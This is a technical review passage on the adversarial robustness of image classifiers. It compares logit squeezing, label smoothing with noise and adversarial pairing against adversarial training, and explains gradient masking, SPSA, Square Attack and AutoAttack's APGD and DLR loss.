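Engstrom and colleagues had not tested the penalties that need little computation, and Kannan and colleagues had released no networks trained with them. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with these penalties and added Gaussian noise. For comparison, they adversarially trained other networks on batches in which half or all of the images were attacked, with and without adversarial pairing. They also tried the recipe of the released ImageNet network, which combines cross-entropy on ordinary images with the adversarial pairing penalty. This recipe still attacks every training image to compute the penalty, so it needs almost as much computation as adversarial training.

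They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random test images per dataset. The first attack on each dataset was PGD with the usual settings, including steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The longer attacks used steps of about 0.2 and 4/255.

| Training | MNIST, 40 steps | MNIST, 200 steps | MNIST, 200 steps, 10,000 restarts | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 400 steps | CIFAR-10, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
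|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
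| Fully adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial, with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had the highest accuracy under the customary attack, eleven points above full adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, it was less accurate than every network trained on attacked images. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies are low because the attack budget, 16/255, is large. On Tiny ImageNet, where the attacks were targeted, accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.8% with squeezing and from 12.2% to 0.7% with clean pairing, close to the 0.4% of an undefended network.

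Mosbach and colleagues may not have tested the best version of logit squeezing. Their squeezed digit classifier scored only 70.6% on a test where Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4%, and Shafahi and colleagues later based their case for squeezing on much heavier noise. But a better-tuned network would still have needed to withstand attacks from multiple starting points, and Kannan and colleagues had run their attack from only one.

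Mosbach and colleagues chose the attack settings by grid search. They ran PGD with many combinations of step size and number of steps, and kept one that lowered accuracy the most. On MNIST, the strongest attacks used more steps and much larger ones. A step of 0.2 is two-thirds of the budget, so a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in three or four steps. An attack with steps this large passes over small bumps in the loss that would trap one with steps of 0.01.

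Plots of the loss on a plane through each image, spanned by two random directions, showed many bumps for clean pairing on MNIST and bumps around some images for squeezing on CIFAR-10. But a distorted loss surface doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. For the MNIST classifier trained on ordinary images with adversarial pairing, the loss had a local maximum at the original image, yet the classifier was still 88.9% accurate after an attack with 10,000 restarts.

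Restarts help because each one may lead to a different local maximum of the loss. If a single run finds an adversarial example with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^R$. For $p = 0.001$, one run misses 99.9% of the time, while 10,000 runs all miss only about 0.005% of the time. Restarts lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing by another 34 points after the grid search, but lowered that of full adversarial training by fewer than five. This took up to two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 in the usual test.

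### Why one run of SPSA missed the weakness

To attack networks whose gradients may mislead, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted an older optimisation method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). At each step the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $v_j$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, evaluates the loss a small distance $\delta$ from the current image in both directions along each vector, and averages the slopes:

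$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta v_j)-L(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\, v_j$$

The attacker then moves the image according to $g$ and projects it back into the budget, as in PGD.

SPSA worked well against defences with missing or vanishing gradients. The PixelDefend defence purifies every image through a long procedure before classifying it, and SPSA lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% to 10%. Uesato and colleagues found SPSA slightly weaker than PGD against an adversarially trained network, which kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They took this as tentative evidence that PGD was close to the best possible attack on such networks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) also used SPSA to test defences, and concluded that several methods of giving important training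 images more weight had masked their gradients.

Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA once per image. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to 54.1% for squeezing and 44.8% for clean pairing, and on CIFAR-10 to 13.6% and 0.3%. All four figures are lower than those from customary PGD, which is one of the warning signs. But SPSA also beat customary PGD on the fully adversarially trained networks, by only two points on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, so part of the difference came from PGD's poor settings. Once PGD had better settings, SPSA no longer beat it on squeezing. SPSA alone would have overstated squeezing's robustness on MNIST, where the SPSA figure was ten times the accuracy left after the restarts.

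The likely reason is that SPSA still climbs to the nearest local maximum of the loss. It averages thousands of small probes to estimate the local gradient, which helps when the attacker cannot compute the gradient directly. On these networks the attacker could compute it, but following it led to local maxima that were of no use to the attack. Uesato and colleagues' default probe changes each pixel by 0.01, which is probably too little to reach past these maxima when the attack may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

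A different gradient-free attack supports this explanation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a random search that changes square patches of the image by as much as the budget allows. One run of at most 20,000 queries per image reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST classifiers to 2.6% with squeezing and 6.1% with clean pairing. SPSA, with 8,192 samples in each of 200 steps, had used more than 1.6 million evaluations on every image that survived it. The 2.6% for squeezing is also a tighter bound than the 5.0% from PGD with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced accuracy with squeezing to 7.2%, about the same as one run of well-tuned PGD, so restarts still mattered there.

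### What remained of adversarial pairing

Adversarial pairing did better than the penalties that needed less compute, but most of its claimed advantage over adversarial training disappeared. When half of each training batch was attacked images, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet (from 9.4% to 13.5%). When all the training images were attacked, it changed that accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points, and lowered accuracy on unaltered Tiny ImageNet images by 4.2 points. With 1,000 test images, chance can easily produce a difference of a point or two. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with half-attacked batches are probably too large to be chance, but pairing may only have made up for the weaker adversarial training in those batches.

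The results also depended on the training attack. The Tiny ImageNet figures above come from networks trained against attacks that targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With untargeted attacks in half of each batch, pairing raised robust accuracy only from 17.9% to 20.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

Results varied most between datasets for the recipe that Engstrom and colleagues had broken on ImageNet, which used pairing but no cross-entropy on attacked images. It matched adversarial training on MNIST and had the highest final accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 10.7%, but its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 17.2% to 0.8%. (Mosbach and colleagues credit this recipe with a gain of 1.7 points on MNIST in their text, but their table lists that gain under pairing with half-attacked batches.) A Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released,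 first trained on the full ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gains were real robustness or more distortion that their attack had not overcome.

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* argued that adversarial pairing works partly by squeezing the logits. A network can reduce the difference between two lists of logits by shrinking both, so the pairing penalty always pushes the scale of the logits towards zero. In CIFAR-10 experiments, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing did, while adding it to a network that already had pairing made robustness worse. However, these robustness measurements used a 10-step PGD attack, and Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 network had also looked better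 than an adversarially trained one under a 10-step attack.

The same paper defended pairing by arguing that Engstrom and colleagues had refuted it only on ImageNet, and that its gains on smaller datasets held up under attacks of as many as 1,000 steps. But running an attack for more steps does not substitute for running it from more starting points. On MNIST, squeezing still had 39.0% accuracy under an attack of 200 large steps from a single start.

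## Smoothing with Gaussian noise as a replacement for adversarial training, 2019 to 2021

Mosbach and colleagues tested logit penalties with modest noise in the training images. Shafahi and colleagues thought the noise mattered far more than anyone had recognised. They argued that very heavy label smoothing or logit squeezing, combined with strong Gaussian noise, has the same main effect on a network as adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with logit squeezing and without any attacks, did better under 20-step PGD than an adversarially trained network.

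### A linear estimate of robustness

Their argument starts from an estimate of the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_k$ that of some wrong class. A small change $\delta$ to the image moves each logit by roughly $\delta^\top \nabla z$, where $\nabla z$ is the logit's gradient with respect to the pixels. The network switches to class $k$ once

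$$z_y + \delta^\top \nabla z_y < z_k + \delta^\top \nabla z_k$$

or, after rearranging, once $\delta^\top(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$ exceeds $z_y - z_k$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving every pixel the full distance in the direction that helps. The left-hand side then equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, which is its $\ell_1$ norm. The attack therefore succeeds when $\varepsilon$ is larger than

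$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1}$$

Shafahi and colleagues call the numerator the logit gap and the denominator the gradient gap. The wrong class with the smallest ratio is the easiest to reach.

Suppose the logit gap is 4.5 and the gradient gap is 300, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The estimated perturbation needed to change the prediction is 4.5/300 = 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, so the attack succeeds. Heavy smoothing might reduce the logit gap to 0.75. If the gradient gap shrinks by the same factor, to 50, the estimate is still 0.015 and the network is as easy to fool as before. The estimate rises only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor. If it shrinks to 15, for example, the estimate is 0.05, which exceeds the budget, and the network withstands the attack.

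To check the formula, Shafahi and colleagues counted the test images whose $\varepsilon_L$ was above the budget. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy, and they measured 56.22%. For an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, it predicted 56.73%, and they measured 95.25%. They describe the estimate as a good ballpark figure for MNIST, which is rather generous given that gap. The close match on CIFAR-10 is also weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because they measured accuracy under FGSM, which relies on the same assumption of linearity. Under 20-step PGD, the same network's accuracy was only 45.84%.

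### Why they added noise

Under the formula, a network becomes more robust if its logit gap widens, its gradients shrink, or the gradients of the different classes align so that no change can lower the correct logit without lowering the others too. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but shrank the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap rose. It also made the logits themselves smaller, and stronger training attacks shrank them further.

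They suspected that the two gaps were linked, and that a developer who forced the logits down directly would shrink the gradients as well. Label smoothing would do this by asking for small logit gaps. Logit squeezing would do it by adding $\beta\|z\|_F$ to the loss, where $\|z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in the batch. (Kannan and colleagues had squared the norm, so the two groups' coefficients are not comparable.)

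The flaw in this reasoning is that a network can satisfy either penalty by scaling its logits down, which divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. Shafahi and colleagues' own measurements on MNIST showed this happening. With smoothing alone, the gradient gap shrank, but the collapse of the logit gap cancelled the benefit. Under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, every network that they trained with smoothing or squeezing but no noise had 0% accuracy. Noise on its own did only a little better, while the combination did far better than either:

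| Training on MNIST | Ordinary images | 40-step PGD, cross-entropy | 40-step PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing ($\alpha = 0.95$), no noise | 99.21% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Squeezing ($\beta = 2$), no noise | 64.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Noise only ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 99.23% | 11.75% | 19.64% |
| Smoothing ($\alpha = 0.5$) with noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 99.29% | 79.12% | 79.24% |
| Squeezing ($\beta = 2$) with noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 99.21% | 79.13% | 78.36% |
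| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 93.9% |

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. With smoothing held at $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 0% without noise to 15.59% at $\sigma = 0.1$, 70.97% at 0.3 and 76.86% at 0.4, then fell to 66.34% at 0.7. Longer training also raised accuracy. The best digit classifier, with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, went from 60.70% after 100,000 training steps to 83.60% after two million.

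Shafahi and colleagues attributed part of the effect to noisy training images extending the penalty beyond the region that ordinary images occupy. Adversarial examples lie slightly outside that region, and without noise, smoothing and squeezing act only on the ordinary images within it.

That account doesn't explain why noise alone does so little, but some simple algebra may. Take two classes, and let $M$ be the logit gap. The smoothed loss is lowest at some finite gap $M^*$ and rises on either side of it, roughly as $\tfrac{c}{2}(M-M^*)^2$ for some positive constant $c$. Noise $n$ changes the gap by about $n^\top\nabla M$, so the average loss over the noise is approximately

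$$L(M^*) + \frac{c}{2}\Big[\big(M(x)-M^*\big)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla M(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The last term penalises the gradient. With one-hot targets there is no finite $M^*$, so the network can reduce the effect of noise by widening the logit gap everywhere while keeping its steep gradients. This fits the measurements by Shafahi and colleagues, in which noise alone mostly widened the logit gap, while noise with smoothing greatly reduced the gradient gap. The approximation holds only for small noise, and 0.5 is not small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is a reason to expect some real gain from combining noise with smoothing.

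Training on Gaussian noise prepares a network for changes much milder than the worst ones within an attack's budget. To first order, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically changes the logit gap $M$ by $\sigma\|\nabla M\|_2$, whereas an attack that can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ changes it by $\varepsilon\|\nabla M\|_1$. The $\ell_1$ norm can be as much as $\sqrt{d}$ times the $\ell_2$ norm for an image with $d$ pixels, and for MNIST $\sqrt{784} = 28$. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can therefore move the gap up to about 17 times as far as typical noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, even though the noise changes most pixels by a similar amount or more.

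### The lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues used a large network, with a budget of 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 20 to 40, both on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. They compared their results with those of a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained for 80,000 steps, using a seven-step attack. Including the extra gradient computations for the attack, that training took about as much computation as 640,000 ordinary steps. Most of the networks trained with noise took 80,000 or 160,000 steps.

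| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | FGSM | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing ($\alpha = 0.95$), $\sigma = 20$ | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| Smoothing ($\alpha = 0.95$), $\sigma = 30$ | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Squeezing ($\beta = 10$), $\sigma = 20$ | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing ($\beta = 10$), $\sigma = 30$ | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
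| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

When the attacker used cross-entropy as its loss, squeezing at $\sigma = 30$ kept 52.30% accuracy, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training, and was also three points more accurate on ordinary images. Smoothing at the same noise level kept 53.93% but lost its lead when the attacker switched to the margin loss. An attacker can choose whichever loss works better, and by that measure none of the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks matched adversarial training; the best kept 42.96%. One network with $\sigma = 40$ fell from 46.82% to 19.27% when only the loss changed.

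The choice of attack loss mattered much more here than for the smoothed network that Fu and colleagues attacked, where it made less than a point of difference. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the target is 0.145 for the correct class and 0.095 for every other, so a network that matches its targets has a logit gap of only 0.42. An attack on the cross-entropy can raise the loss from 1.93 to nearly 2.3 by bringing all ten logits almost level, without any wrong class overtaking the correct one. An attack on the margin loss targets the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. Presumably the noise changed the shape of the loss surface enough to make the choice between these losses matter.

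The change of loss also undermines Shafahi and colleagues' conclusion that heavier noise makes networks more resistant to iterative attacks. At $\alpha = 0.95$, going from $\sigma = 20$ to $\sigma = 30$ raised accuracy by eleven points under cross-entropy but lowered it slightly under the margin loss, so the extra noise had probably weakened the cross-entropy attack without making the network more robust. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the same increase raised accuracy by seven points under both losses, which looks more like a real improvement.

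If the networks were as close to linear as the estimate assumes, the single large step of FGSM would be almost the best possible attack. But moving from FGSM to 20-step PGD lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 points for the squeezed networks, compared with about ten for the adversarially trained network. The squeezed networks' loss surfaces must curve a good deal within the perturbation budget, so the linear argument does not explain their robustness well.

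Shafahi and colleagues also reported up to 73.73% accuracy under black-box seven-step attacks, against 64.38% for an adversarially trained network. They computed the attacks on a publicly available adversarially trained network and applied them to their own, while the 64.38% came from Madry and colleagues' separate experiments. These attacks may transfer less well to a network trained on noise than to another adversarially trained one, which would favour the noise-trained network in this comparison. Transfer attacks also give only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, since the same networks kept far less accuracy under white-box PGD.

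On CIFAR-100, the squeezed network kept 30.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 26.00% under 200-step PGD, compared with 17.08% and 16.50% for adversarial training. But the adversarial training here used only a two-step attack, which makes it much weaker than the seven-step version. The squeezed network also saved a modest amount of time, training in 28.8 hours rather than 34.3. With half as many training steps, its accuracy under 200-step PGD fell to 18.09%.

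### The stronger tests and their gaps

Shafahi and colleagues knew that a distorted loss surface could make PGD fail, and they attacked one CIFAR-10 network, squeezed with $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 30$, more thoroughly. With the cross-entropy loss and 20 steps, accuracy fell from 52.3% after one run to 49.86% after nine and had stopped falling by then. With the margin loss, more steps had a larger effect:

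| PGD steps on the margin loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues described this as a small decline, but it removes the lead. At 1,000 steps the squeezed network was five points below adversarial training's 45.84%, and they conceded that it was less robust under such strong attacks. The 45.84% was measured with only 20 steps, though, and they pointed out that longer attacks also lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. But that drop is usually small. Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 0.1 points between 20 and 40 steps, while the squeezed network lost 4.4.

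They raised the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, and used the restarts with cross-entropy, the less effective loss. A single run on the margin loss lowered accuracy slightly more (to 49.73%) than nine runs on cross-entropy (to 49.86%). They did not report the obvious combination, many restarts of a long attack on the margin loss, or a search over step sizes. Mosbach and colleagues had found in 2018 that all of these mattered for squeezed networks. Shafahi and colleagues ran no stronger attacks on their digit classifiers, so the 83.60% comes from the same kind of 40-step test that had greatly overstated the robustness of Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed classifier.

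The check with an unbounded attack is also less reassuring than Shafahi and colleagues suggested. They attacked the same squeezed network with growing budgets:

| Budget (of 255) | Steps | Step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 2 | 14.48% |
| 60 | 40 | 2 | 9.02% |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 2.07% |
| 150 | 50 | 4 | 0.22% |
| 255 | 200 | 2 | 0.00% |

Accuracy does reach zero, so the attack doesn't fail completely. But PGD still failed on 14.48% of images at a budget of 50, which is more than six times the usual one. Some of those images may have no adversarial example within that budget, so the failures don't prove that the attack was getting stuck, although that seems the likelier explanation. A few restarts at that budget would have helped to settle it.

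As a further check, they plotted the loss around the first eight validation images and found smooth surfaces. Some plots used two random directions, and others used one random direction and the sign of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a plane through it covers very little of what an iterative attack can reach, and eight images are a small sample.

One network in the complete CIFAR-10 results, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 30$, shows two of the usual warning signs of masking. It classified 90.59% of ordinary images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 2.04% and transfer attacks to about 10%, but 20-step white-box PGD, which should be stronger than either, only reduced it to 33.89%. Networks with similar settings kept around 70% under FGSM and the transfer attacks, so the odd result may come from a mistake in the experiment rather than from masking. Either way, 33.89%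 cannot be a tight bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

In *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, a set of reading notes on the paper, Li (2020) lists it as withdrawn from ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, and mentions that reviewers had presented evidence of possible gradient masking. Li considered the reviewers unfair and overconfident, and admired the analysis of the logits, but doubted that the linear approximation would hold for larger changes. This account is second-hand, so it adds little to the measurements above.

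### Choosing where the probability goes

Goibert and Elvis Dohmatob tried to improve label smoothing without adding noise. They kept the correct class at $1-\alpha$ and asked where the remaining $\alpha$ should go. If $q'$ is the distribution that receives it, $\mathbf{y}$ the one-hot target and $z$ the list of logits, the loss for one image becomes

$$-\log p_y + \alpha\,(\mathbf{y}-q')^\top z$$

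Every choice of $q'$ is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the distance between the correct logit and some average of the wrong ones. Standard smoothing, in this convention, spreads $\alpha$ evenly over the wrong classes. They proposed three alternatives, all of which depend on the network's current output:

- Adversarial label smoothing gives all of $\alpha$ to the class with the lowest logit, which is the choice that makes the loss as large as possible.
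- Boltzmann label smoothing gives each wrong class a share proportional to $e^{-z_k/T}$. A temperature $T$ near zero reproduces the adversarial version, and a very high one reproduces standard smoothing.
- Second-best label smoothing gives all of $\alpha$ to the wrong class that the network considers most likely.

They presented the adversarial version as the counterpart of adversarial training, with the worst label in place of the worst image. But an untargeted attacker is least likely to aim for the class with the lowest logit, so reducing the gap to that class has no obvious effect on the attack. Second-best smoothing instead penalises a large lead over the closest competing class, and that lead is the numerator of Shafahi and colleagues' estimate. Either method helps only if the gradients shrink faster than the logit gap.

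A toy problem from Goibert and Dohmatob shows that softened labels can help in principle. It has two classes and independent, normally distributed features, some of which differ strongly between the classes and some only weakly. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact accuracy under the best possible attack, so masking cannot distort the result. The classifier that is best on unaltered data weights every feature equally, even though a moderate attack can reverse the weak ones. Adversarial smoothing moved weight towards the strong features and gave higher accuracy under attack, especially for small $\alpha$. This result does not establish whether deep networks behave similarly on photographs.

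For real images, they tested small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM and its iterative version, the basic iterative method (BIM), with budgets of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they left out 0.4 for SVHN and ResNet18. They also used Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary. For the convolutional digit classifier, accuracy under BIM was:

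| Training on MNIST | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard smoothing, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 94.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Adversarial smoothing, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 94.7% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Boltzmann smoothing, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 94.6% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| Second-best smoothing, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 94.5% | 84.1% | 80.8% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |

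These figures are hard to believe as measures of robustness. Moving half a per cent of the probability appears to raise accuracy from 0% to more than 80% at a budget of 0.4, and doubling the budget from 0.2 barely lowers accuracy for three of the four methods. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. Accuracy that barely changes under a much larger budget is a classic warning sign that an evaluation overstates robustness. The larger budget did make the attack stronger against the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy dropped by 44 points. More smoothing also lowered accuracy, to 38.9% at the largest budget for Boltzmann smoothing with $\alpha = 0.4$.

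DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, and Goibert and Dohmatob mention no cut-off. Without one, every network's true accuracy is zero. The digit classifier with second-best smoothing at $\alpha = 0.4$ kept 47.4% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 2.6% for ordinary training. The search must therefore have failed on nearly half the images. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledged in a footnote that for two of their set-ups, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they had stopped this attack too early and that more iterations would have broken the networks. Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for smoothing without noise on CIFAR-10, using improved attacks.

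### A verdict of gradient masking, and a missing test

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, examined Gaussian noise combined with label smoothing and concluded that the combination does not make a network more robust. They suspected that accuracy under attack could mislead when the attack was poor, so they looked at the quality of the adversarial examples. Because robust networks tend to have loss surfaces with little curvature, they used curvature to measure both the strength of adversarial examples and the robustness of a network. They combined this measure with the usual test for gradient masking, which compares black-box and white-box attacks.

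They applied these methods to representative adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. For some defences they judged false, performance was up to 32% lower than in earlier evaluations. This is the largest drop among several defences, so it can't be taken as a measure of how much noise with smoothing had been overrated.

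Their conclusion is consistent with the signs of curvature in Shafahi and colleagues' own results, especially the large gap between FGSM and PGD. But curvature is indirect evidence, since one of Mosbach and colleagues' digit classifiers had withstood a very strong attack despite its distorted loss surface. Showing that an attack was misled also doesn't establish how much accuracy would remain under a better one. The gradient penalty implied by noise and softened targets could provide some protection even if PGD results overstate it.

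AutoAttack would be a much better test, but nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for Shafahi and colleagues' original recipe, which combines heavy smoothing or squeezing with strong noise and uses no adversarial examples in training. The nearest later work, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), studied label smoothing as a possible cause of gradient masking, but in networks that also had adversarial training. The tightest bound for the squeezed CIFAR-10 network therefore remains the 40.94% that Shafahi and colleagues measured themselves, and a long margin-loss attack with many restarts would probably lower it.

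## Adaptive attacks and the standard test, 2019 onwards

Before 2020, the developers of a defence usually chose the attacks that tested it, and they had little incentive to keep looking for one that broke it. In the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues asked developers to state the exact threat model, attack their own defence with full knowledge of how it works, check that the attacks have converged, and release their code and trained networks. They also warned that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Stopping adversarial examples computed on an undefended network is no evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who knows about it.

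*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. But the tests were often poor. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and brought the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had claimed. Many developers had reused an attack adapted to a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

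A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) responded to the same problem in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They introduced AutoAttack, a test with nothing for the user to tune, because they had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide could get the evaluation wrong. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

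### The four parts of AutoAttack

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are APGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targeting each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen class, treating that boundary as locally linear. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that had already worked well on digit classifiers trained with logit squeezing.

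| Attack | Effort per image | Largest gap to the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

The last column shows the furthest each attack fell behind the best one on any of Croce and Hein's test networks. Three of the four did very badly on at least one network, which is the main reason for combining them. Even when two attacks reduce accuracy to the same level, they may succeed on different images, so combining them can reduce accuracy further than either does alone.

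An image that survives every attack in the standard test has faced 1,900 gradient-based steps. That is far more than the customary 20 or 40, but about a thousandth of the two million that Mosbach and colleagues used on each surviving digit.

### The automatic step size

APGD begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. Each update combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, a form of momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

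- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not reduce the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving its step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. It explores the allowed region with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best candidate with smaller steps in later stretches. This avoids much of the problem in Fu and colleagues' tests, where a 20-step attack with smaller steps missed adversarial examples that a 10-step attack had found.

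Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three fixed step sizes, on 43 networks. With the DLR loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 35 networks. In most of the cases where APGD did worse, the best fixed step was an extreme $2\varepsilon$, which Croce and Hein took as a sign of gradient masking. At that size, PGD behaves more like a random search partly guided by the gradient. Mosbach and colleagues had also needed very large steps against squeezed networks, which are trained with a penalty on the logits. On such a network, PGD with large fixed steps may still find adversarial examples that APGD misses.

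### The difference of logits ratio

Write $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}, \dots$ for the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss. The denominator measures how widely the logits are spread. Take four logits, 4, 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. The DLR is $(3-4)/(4-1) = -1/3$. Multiplying all four by ten gives $(30-40)/(40-10) = -10/30$, which is again $-1/3$. The other two losses do change:

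| Loss | Logits 4, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.000045 |
| Margin loss | −1 | −10 |
| DLR | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The DLR is a ratio of differences between logits, so it doesn't change when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it. A network therefore can't weaken an attack on this loss merely by changing the scale of its logits, which is how defensive distillation had worked.

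Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the scale of its logits. It classified 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. When they divided its logits by a large constant, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

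The version with a chosen target class $t$ is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

It needs at least four classes, and the untargeted version needs three, so neither can test a two-class classifier, such as one that separates malware from harmless files.

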